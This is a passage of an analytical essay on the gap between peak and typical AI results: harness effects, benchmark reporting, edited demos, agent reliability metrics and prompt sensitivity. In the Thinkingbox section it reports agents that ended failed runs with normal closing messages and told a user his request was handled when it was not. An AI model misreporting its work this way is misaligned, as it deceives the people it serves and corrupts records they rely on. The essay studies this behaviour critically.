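| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better results also cost less, so extra computation can't explain them. Each headline figure is the best of six effort settings, which introduces some selection, but all six results in the Provider Adapter harness were within about three points of each other.

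It is debatable which of the two is closer to typical performance. OpenAI had argued for its own settings some weeks before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, do neither. If customers always have these settings on, the higher score is the typical one, and a test without them underestimates the performance customers get.

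ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. It wants to compare all models through the same minimal interface, and it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. Both positions seem reasonable to hold at once, since p depends on the model and harness together. The problem is comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

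Other developers have since reported similar jumps. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, claim that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with it, a result they measured themselves, and list the model at 30.16% without it. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code, and it wrote maze solvers and programs that predicted how guards would move. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

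### Spending more computation

A score can be a peak even if the system had only one attempt. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, on the first attempt (pass@1). Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, got 11% from the same model, also at pass@1. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay written soon afterwards, cites Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who attributed the gap to OpenAI's use of drastically longer reasoning times than its users could get.

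The essay puts more weight on the kind of problem. When the author tested o3-mini, it struggled with school competition problems that required proofs, and the author suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed less creativity than their difficulty suggested. Longer reasoning and an unrepresentative set of tasks could both have contributed.

xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 produced a more visible dispute about computation. A chart of scores on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, showed Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. But the tops of the Grok 3 bars came from majority votes over 64 attempts, and OpenAI's bar showed single attempts only. With single attempts for both, o3-mini-high was ahead. An xAI co-founder answered that OpenAI had published similar charts of its own models. That may be a fair complaint about OpenAI, but it doesn't make the comparison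 any more informative.

### Editing the record

Google's December 2023 film of its Gemini model is the standard example of editing. A person drew pictures and played hand games while Gemini appeared to watch and comment aloud in real time. Google had actually given the model still images and written prompts. For rock, paper, scissors, the prompt included the hint that it was a game. Google's note under the video disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but left out the most important change, the use of still images and written prompts. Gemini's answers may have been typical for the prompts it received, but repeated runs would not have corrected the film's misleading account of the task.

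The start-up Cognition faced a similar objection after it launched its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024 with a video of the agent completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a software developer, compared the footage with the job advertisement and the public code. He argued that some of the bugs Devin fixed on screen were in code it had written itself, and that it had not delivered what the client asked for, which viewers could not have checked without reading the advertisement.

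Figures can also change after publication. TNW reports that the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the live post gave 99.99%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort and the live one is close to its result at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. He proposes that companies state what they changed, which would at least let readers see whether the revisions consistently favour the company's own models.

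### Human help

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a biological discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples". Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and cut them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar pattern.

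Nobody disputes that the scientists supplied five example enzymes and did the laboratory work. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said within days that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, he says he used Claude regularly for the last three of those years and shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about the enzymes. He is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on this material, but says he can't be sure and allows that "coincidences happen".

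Anthropic denies this, saying that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. It also says it knew of no published work describing the system. Its technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), adds that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. The transcripts are decent evidence of how the run went, but they can't rule out the possibility, raised by Mestre, that earlier training made the model more likely to treat those repeats as interesting.

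NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used his unpublished work. Independent discovery is plausible. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that a Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system. Still, a reader of the announcement cannot tell whether it shows what Claude does alone or after years of contact with a specialist. Running the same search on enzyme families that no user had discussed with Claude, and publishing the searches that found nothing, would help more than arguing further about this case.

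### When one success is enough

A best case still has value. A proof found after a hundred failures is as valid as one found on the first attempt. The checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, or its negation, from a short list of permitted axioms. Astra's disproof of conjecture 1, a problem from 1931, therefore stands whether it took one attempt or four. A mathematician needs to know the price including failures. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, that is about $10,000 per solved conjecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom reasonably suggest is modest for an important open problem. The same reasoning applies to a program that passes a thorough, independent test suite.

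A research demonstration may also aim only to show that something is possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the AI results in research mathematics "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions, then lists questions they leave open. One genuine success refutes the claim that no AI system can do a task. Typical results can even hide such a success. The fixed Erdős run recorded no credit for conjectures 1, 548 and 571, all of which Astra could resolve with more money or more attempts. Requiring proofs in Lean may hide further ability. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its ordinary written proof took 18 pages, and a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines.

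This defence depends on the check, and a check covers only part of what people usually claim. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that Lean can settle whether a proof holds, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Lean also does not detect whether somebody has already published the answer. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions in the literature, which is useful but is a different ability from solving open problems.

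Checking results can also be expensive, and failed attempts then add to the expense. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, tests AI systems on research problems with proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Its organisers needed a pool of thirty expert referees for 39 submissions. If most submissions are wrong, the experts' time may cost more than the computation. The enzyme case is even harder to check, because nobody yet knows what the new system does, and only more laboratory work can show whether what the agent found is valuable.

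The defence of showing the best attempt fails if a failed attempt does damage. A user can discard a coding agent's bad fixes, but a payment sent to the wrong account has already left. The defence also doesn't support a claim about the next task, however carefully somebody checked the last one.

### What a report needs to state

A reader can work out the typical result only if the report gives six facts. Astra's fixed run on the Erdős conjectures illustrates them.

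| Fact | Astra on the 68 Erdős conjectures |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | One per conjecture |
| Selection rule | Bloom chose the conjectures in advance; no selection among outputs |
| Help given | No human guidance; Lean, computer algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 papers |
| Budget | $300 and 72 hours per attempt |
| Verifier | A proof checker, working from a fixed Lean statement of each conjecture |
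| Failures | 66 |

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the benchmark's software calculated its costs at an older model's rates and allowed up to $572 per attempt. Astra disproved conjecture 1 in that run, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom noticed the error and did not count the result. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three.

The selection rule should include the rule for stopping. Suppose a developer runs the coding agent with p = 0.2 until it first succeeds, on attempt K, and reports "one success in K attempts". Taken as an estimate of p, this is too high on average:

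$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{K}\right]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p(1-p)^{k-1}}{k}=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}\approx 0.40$$

The average reported rate is twice the true one, even though the developer has hidden nothing, because a lucky success on the first attempt is recorded as 100%. Fixing the number of runs beforehand removes the bias. A short caption on a film of the agent could then read: "One of 20 planned runs, 4 of which passed the project's tests; no human input; $3 per run."

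## How far apart are peak and typical results in current systems?

The gap between peak and typical results varies widely between AI systems, even those with the same average score. The most detailed measurements for current models come from Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues' test of business agents. Its 507 tasks are set in five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of an online bank and a consultancy. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

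A simulated customer or employee asks for something, such as a refund or access to a program, and often leaves out facts that the agent needs. The agent has to ask for them, look up records, follow the organisation's written policy and change the right entries. A program then compares the final database with the single state that Li and colleagues defined as correct. The run fails if a change is missing, a value is wrong or the agent made an extra change. In thirty tasks, the agent's last message is also checked, for example for confidential information about a hotel.

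| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | In 1 to 19 runs | In no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.3% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

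### Equal averages, different agents

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had success rates one point apart across all runs, which is well within the margin of error. But Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for Astra, while Astra succeeded on every run for more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3 did.

The two models' success rates are spread very differently across tasks. Astra either always succeeded or always failed on 378 of the 507 tasks, so it resembles the imaginary benchmark in which every task has p = 1 or p = 0. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks, which is closer to an even spread of success rates between 0 and 1. An even spread would give a pass@20 of 95%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differ in the same way, though less sharply. Their pass@1 is nearly equal, but Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that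 it solved on every attempt, and GPT-5.4 had more that it solved at least once.

The pass^20 column slightly overstates some models' reliability. Li and colleagues used the shortcut (c/n)^k, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of a solved task. Counting only tasks with 20 successes gives 13.4% for Kimi-K3 and 45.6% for Astra. The published figure for Opus 5 already matches its share of tasks with 20 successes, 241 out of 507.

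If a firm gave Astra and Kimi-K3 a random mix of these tasks, each would complete about the same number. But if the firm first tested both models 20 times on each kind of task, it could assign Astra the 231 kinds that Astra always completed and keep the rest for people. Kimi-K3 would get only 68, and it would have passed the test on some of those by luck. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a model that succeeded 20 times out of 20 on a task would still have a 1 in 22 chance of failing the next time.

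Kimi-K3's 94% would be very useful to a firm that could retry until an attempt succeeded. Firms usually can't do that in this kind of work, because a mistaken refund is hard to undo and, outside the benchmark, no program has the correct final state to check against.

Astra's 147 complete failures are harder to explain. Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of these tasks at least once, so most of them can be solved. Astra may have consistently read some policies in a way the answer key did not allow. Li and colleagues tried to remove tasks with more than one defensible outcome but may have missed some. The settings could also have limited Astra's results, since the agents ran at medium reasoning effort with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply. Pass@20 measures the best of 20 attempts under one set of conditions, so Astra's peak with a better harness or more computation could be well above 71%.

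Performance also depends on the kind of work. Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of runs for the online shop and 50% for the hotel company. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 69% for the shop and 8% for the car insurer. A video of Opus 4.6 successfully handling a return would have been fairly typical of its work for the shop, but almost no help in predicting how it would perform for the car insurer.

### How the failed runs went wrong

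Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs into four types by fixed rules. Averaged over 14 models, the shares were:

| Type of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup | 79.9% |
| The agent changed the records but left them in the wrong state | 10.3% |
| The agent ended with the user's request unresolved | 7.0% |
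| The agent never made the required change | 2.9% |

For Astra and Opus 5, the first type accounts for over 96% of failures. But the rules check for tool errors first, so a run with both a tool error and a wrong update counts only as a tool error. The 80% figure therefore shows how often tool errors were present, and some of those failures may have had another cause.

In one failed run, a bank employee asked for a higher level of access to an internal program after a promotion. Under the policy, the agent should have treated this as a new access request. Instead, it tried to grant the higher level directly, and the system rejected the attempt because the employee already had access. The agent then told him that he qualified, though it had not fixed the problem.

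Many failures like this one would look like successes to someone who watched only the conversation, and that person would overestimate the success rate. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some records and ended the conversation with a normal closing message. In 43%, the final database contained at least one change that should not have been there, so anyone who ran the agent again would start from damaged records.

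Some of the variation between runs came from the test itself. The simulated user words its replies differently each time, and an automatic check flagged 6% of its follow-up messages as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined. Connection errors also counted as failed runs. These factors make agents look less consistent than they are, but under the same conditions Astra and Opus 5 each solved more than 230 tasks every time.

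Training can turn occasional successes into frequent ones. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that led to successful runs. They used 187 separate tasks in the same sandbox, favouring those the model solved sometimes but not always. Its pass@1 on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, higher than Astra's or Kimi-K3's. A lighter form of training raised the older Qwen3.6-27B from 32.9% to 53.2%. These gains may not carry over to work outside the sandbox, but they suggest that a high pass@20 can indicate that further training would make a model succeed more often.

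### Has reliability improved along with accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University concluded that 24 months of model releases had brought only small gains in reliability, although accuracy had risen steadily. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026, on the airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

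Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing. After every task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used these results to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure | Weight in the overall score |
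|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | How similar the outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs are across runs | One third |
| Robustness (three) | How much accuracy falls with tool faults, changed formats or reworded instructions | One third |
| Predictability (three) | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results | One third |
| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are | None |

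The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their average success rate. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at telling which of their own answers were wrong. Outcomes also remained inconsistent across runs.

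This last result depends on how the researchers score consistency. For a task with success rate p, their formula, which they corrected after an earlier preprint, divides the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), by the largest possible variance, 0.25, and subtracts the result from one. That simplifies to (2p − 1)², which they average over tasks. The score is 0.81 at p = 0.05, zero at p = 0.5, and 0.81 again at p = 0.95, so an agent that improves from almost always failing to succeeding half the time drops from a high score to zero.

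The researchers intend their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but this one is not. If a is the average success rate over all tasks and V is the variance of the success rates between tasks, the score equals

$$C_{\text{out}} = (2a-1)^2 + 4V$$

An agent with an average success rate of 5% must score at least 0.81, no matter how its successes are spread across tasks. An appendix to the paper describes the score as normalised by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy a, which would mean dividing V by a(1 − a) instead of 0.25. This adjusted score, V/(a(1 − a)), is zero when every task has the same success rate and one when every task has p = 0 or p = 1.

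Thinkingbox shows how much this matters, because V can be calculated for each model from Li and colleagues' standard errors. Both scores in the table are calculated from those standard errors.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Outcome consistency | Adjusted for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
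| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Mistral-Large-3 gets the highest outcome consistency of the five because it nearly always fails. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the number of tasks solved every time more than tripled, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.78 to 0.85. Outcome consistency does work well for comparing two models with similar accuracy, and it clearly separates Astra from Kimi-K3.

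Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to mean that users can tell in advance what an agent will do, not that it succeeds on nearly every attempt. An agent that always fails at a task is at least predictable. They acknowledge that some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they keep failing them. Repeated failure could also partly explain their finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research, attributes this finding to large models having more ways to solve a task, and concludes that scaling alone will not make agents reliable. One would want to compare small and large models at equal accuracy before accepting this reasoning.

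This problem doesn't overturn the paper's main conclusion, since outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, but the other parts have complications too. Within the consistency third, variation in the types and order of an agent's actions counts as much as variation in its outcomes, and so does variation in its costs. An agent that succeeded every time by different routes would therefore lose points. The predictability third comes from the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between stated confidence and the result. For an agent that always states its true success rate p, this part equals 1 − p(1 − p), which is again lowest at p = 0.5. For an overconfident agent, rising accuracy automatically improves the score. Since rising accuracy can raise or lower the overall score, a flat trend is hard to interpret without looking at the parts separately. The results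 for reworded instructions and for recognising wrong answers are stronger evidence that some aspects of reliability have lagged.

Five runs per task is also a small sample. With five runs, a task with a success probability of 0.5 gets an average outcome consistency of 0.2, although its true score is zero. Rabanser and colleagues note that each benchmark had only one harness, and that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

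They also answer the objection that reliability need not be measured separately because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model with perfect accuracy, which always succeeds and can always be certain of it. But current models are far from perfect, and two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Astra and Kimi-K3 are an example. Comparing them supports measuring reliability separately, but doesn't show whether reliability improves as accuracy rises. On Thinkingbox, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic solve far more tasks every time than older models do, and neither was among the 15 that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

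Faulty tasks can distort all of these measures. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher than on the full set for all the agents, and predictability and safety were higher for nearly all, but consistency did not reliably improve. This makes sense because an agent that always gives the right answer to a task with a wrong key fails every time, so it appears inaccurate and overconfident but perfectly consistent. Removing the faulty tasks makes the accuracy figures more trustworthy, but leaves only 26 tasks for measuring the other properties.

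### Where more attempts stopped helping

Twenty attempts may be too few to reach a system's peak, since a system that fails a task 20 times could still have a small chance of solving it. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI looked for the point at which more attempts stop helping, using 290 private problems from the first three difficulty tiers of FrontierMath. The answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so a model can hardly ever guess one. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times and compared the results with 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could also search the web.

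| Number of runs | Problems GPT-5 solved at least once | Problems ChatGPT Agent solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (29%) | 80 (27%) |
| 2 | 101 (35%) | 99 (34%) |
| 4 | 114 (39%) | 117 (40%) |
| 8 | 123 (43%) | 130 (45%) |
| 16 | 130 (45%) | 142 (49%) |
| 32 | 134 (46%) | |

Each doubling of the number of runs helped GPT-5 less than the previous one. The first doubling let it solve 16 more problems, and the last let it solve four more. The first reduced the unsolved share by 8% and the last by 2.5%, whereas under a power law every doubling would have reduced it by the same proportion. This suggests that GPT-5 had almost no chance of solving many of the remaining problems. Epoch AI extended the trend and estimated that GPT-5 would not solve more than 50% of the problems, however many runs it had.

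As a check, Epoch AI picked ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. After 132 failures, the success rate on each problem is probably below about 2%, though it need not be zero. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it, even though the problem is arguably within its reach.

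Epoch AI also made the ten problems a hard selection by drawing them only from those that no other model had solved. Extra attempts would have been more likely to succeed on the 31 other problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs but at least one other model had solved. Because of a software bug, GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort instead of high, but the high setting scored only two points more in a single standard run.

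Switching to a different system helped more than running GPT-5 again. Together, 127 runs of various models solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that nothing else had solved, and Epoch AI thinks web search is the likely reason, since some problems depend on obscure results. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in its 32 runs. Several groups of runs solved most of the other solved problems, so models from different companies seemed to have similar strengths.

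Epoch AI guessed that all these models together, given unlimited runs, would solve at most 70% of the problems. This rough estimate adds together the possible gains from each group of models as if they never overlapped. Some of the remaining problems may have been faulty. Epoch AI allowed for errors in up to 10% of the set, which would leave about 20% that were sound but that the models probably could not solve.

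These limits applied to the models of October 2025. Within a year GPT-6 Astra had resolved several open Erdős conjectures, so the unsolved FrontierMath problems don't mark a limit on AI in general. Epoch AI projected that models would score 70% in a single run in the first half of 2026.

Across all 127 runs, the models together solved 57% of the problems at least once. A model could therefore raise its single-run score from 29% to 57% just by becoming reliable on those problems. A higher score would require solving new ones, and a score of 70% would require solving at least 38 of them.

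## Why are claims that AI cannot do a task refuted so early?

One genuine success refutes a claim that AI cannot do a task, because the claim means that no run would succeed, whatever the model, prompt or settings. Showing that AI does the task dependably takes a long series of successes, since it must succeed on nearly every run. As success rates rise from near zero, the first success therefore comes well before anyone could rely on the system.

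Suppose people around the world make N attempts at a task between them, and a firm would need k successes in a row before it trusted a system with the job. The chance of at least one success in N attempts, and the chance of k successes in a row, reach one half at these success rates:

$$p_{\text{first}} = 1-2^{-1/N} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dependable}} = 2^{-1/k}$$

If an AI system succeeds at a task 0.07% of the time, 1,000 independent attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one success. An even chance of ten successes in a row requires a success rate of about 93%, and a hundred in a row requires 99.3%. At rates between 0.07% and 93%, somebody has probably refuted the claim that AI cannot do the task, but a firm that needs ten successes in a row would still be unwise to use the system. People also tend to make many attempts at the tasks they argue about. A published claim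 of impossibility gives others a reason to try, they can choose any model, and those who fail rarely write about it.

The first success at a task can't come after dependable success, but logic doesn't determine how far apart they are. If a new model raised the probability of success, p, directly from 0 to 1, both would arrive on the same day.

### Failure as evidence

On 17 July 2020, Gwern reminded other users of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that most of the time when GPT-3 had failed him, he later found a prompt and settings that worked. In his essay on the model, he argues that the question is whether any prompt works, and compares a single failed prompt to an IQ test given to a child who dislikes the psychologist. The child could easily do badly for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but would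 be unlikely to do well by accident. He cites a benchmark on word meanings, where GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's own paper but above 70% with a better prompt.

The rule needs qualification in both directions. A success proves knowledge only if a lucky guess is unlikely, and GPT-3 would get about half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing at random. Searching for a prompt that works also selects for lucky successes, and a prompt can make the task easier or even give away the answer. Failures do provide some evidence, since n failures in a row limit the success rate to about 3/n, but only for the prompt and settings that produced them.

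Even 1,000 failures can leave knowledge undetected. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and drew 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model processes a question together with a proposed answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct. They had trained it on other questions. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact as

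$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here Ω contains every pair of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer ã to the question q, and S is the probe's score. K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, so K = 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

When the model had never produced the correct answer, Gekhman and colleagues added it to the list by hand. In 9% of the questions, the probe then ranked it above every wrong answer. The figure fell to 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The model, Gemma, strongly favoured "BMW" and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses"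 first.

This makes a model's persistent failure to answer correctly weaker evidence that it lacks the information. But recognising the right answer in a list is easier than recalling it, and an answer that never reaches the output doesn't help a user who asked an open question. For about five in six of the questions that a model never got right, the probe didn't rank the correct answer first either, so persistent failure usually did go with missing knowledge, as far as this probe could detect. The gap also varied a lot between models, and the experiment was too expensive to run on larger ones.

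### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) asked GPT-3 how many eyes a giraffe has, and it answered correctly. When he asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered "one". It also answered that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker used OpenAI's default prompt for this kind of session, which contains five sensible questions with their answers. He recommended nonsense questions for telling a machine from a person, but warned that a different prompt could change GPT-3's behaviour drastically.

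Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon found a prompt that made GPT-3 reject the absurd questions. It described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of that reply. Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports a wider test with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The nonsense question it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square.

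That tally slightly overstates GPT-3's success. GPT-3 first rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples in the prompt that started with "how" were nonsense. It answered after the tester added two sensible "how" questions to the prompt, and the tally counts this as a success. The tally also leaves out 13 other sensible questions, six of which GPT-3 rejected. Those six, including one about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, were all similar to nonsense examples in the prompt.

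The argument resumed in June 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions as evidence that it didn't understand the concepts in them. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post by the LessWrong user rictic, answered him with a shorter version of the "yo be real" prompt. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added "I don't know" as a third permitted answer, gave three examples, and published every question he ran with this prompt.

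Davis asked GPT-3 whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and it dismissed the question as nonsense. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart but was "certainly not reliable". His sample was small, as he noted, and his prompt differed from rictic's. But he reran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording, and GPT-3 again rejected the meaningful questions it had rejected before.

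One reader of rictic's post tried the same prompt and got "yo be real" in reply to a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents. Gwern, another reader, reran the list of questions with a setting that generates 20 completions and keeps the most probable, and most of the answers became sensible. He blamed the earlier result on bad sampling, since each bad answer becomes part of the text that GPT-3 continues. His run still gave doubtful names for Harding's great-grandparents, and it dismissed as nonsense a question about fitting ten elephants into a Tesla, which the first reader's run had answered correctly. Best-of-20 sampling may well show what GPT-3 could do, but an ordinary user in 2022 would have got something closer to the first reader's transcript.

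A different reader pointed out that warning of nonsense in the prompt changes the task. He guessed that a question in ordinary text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and that the warning raises this to about 1 in 3. By Bayes' rule, getting from 1 in 3 to 80% confidence takes evidence that is eight times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. An odd combination of words might be enough. Getting there from 1 in 10,000 takes evidence that is about 40,000 times as likely, which probably requires some grasp of the subject. His starting figures are guesses, but they are so far apart that their exact values hardly matter.

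The prompt therefore refuted the claim that GPT-3 had no ability to separate sense from nonsense. It did not show whether GPT-3 could notice nonsense without a warning, which is what Lacker's questions had tested. Other readers later reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's examples without the prompt, though one added that such models still often made things up.

### The image bet

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. This was a failure of compositionality, which means combining parts in the way a description specifies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected ordinary progress to solve the problem soon. A commenter called Vitor thought that truly solving it would be about as hard as building a general human-level AI. Alexander bet Vitor $100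 that by June 2025 an image model would draw at least three of five chosen scenes correctly in every detail. The model would produce ten images per scene, and at least one had to be correct.

Under these terms, a model could have won the bet while getting most of its images wrong. If it draws every scene correctly with the same probability p per image, then at p = 6.7% its pass@10 is 50%, and it has an even chance of passing at least three of the five scenes.

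Alexander claimed victory in his three-year bet after three months. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that Google's Imagen had passed three scenes, with the best of ten pictures shown for each. Imagen wasn't allowed to draw people, so robots stood in for them, and Alexander was lenient about a robot farmer that was identifiable as a farmer mainly by its little hat. Another Google model, PARTI, passed two scenes but got a third right only in its eleventh image, one more than the limit of ten.

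Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten raters to judge the pictures. Only the cat in a top hat clearly passed. Nobody accepted the farmer, and the raters split five to five on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail. The company also had workers guess the prompts from the pictures alone, and none guessed that the bell was on the tail. People find things in a picture more easily when they know what it should contain, as Alexander did. He withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

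In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer models on the original scenes. Midjourney failed on all 50 images. DALL-E 3 passed two scenes, one fewer than Alexander needed.

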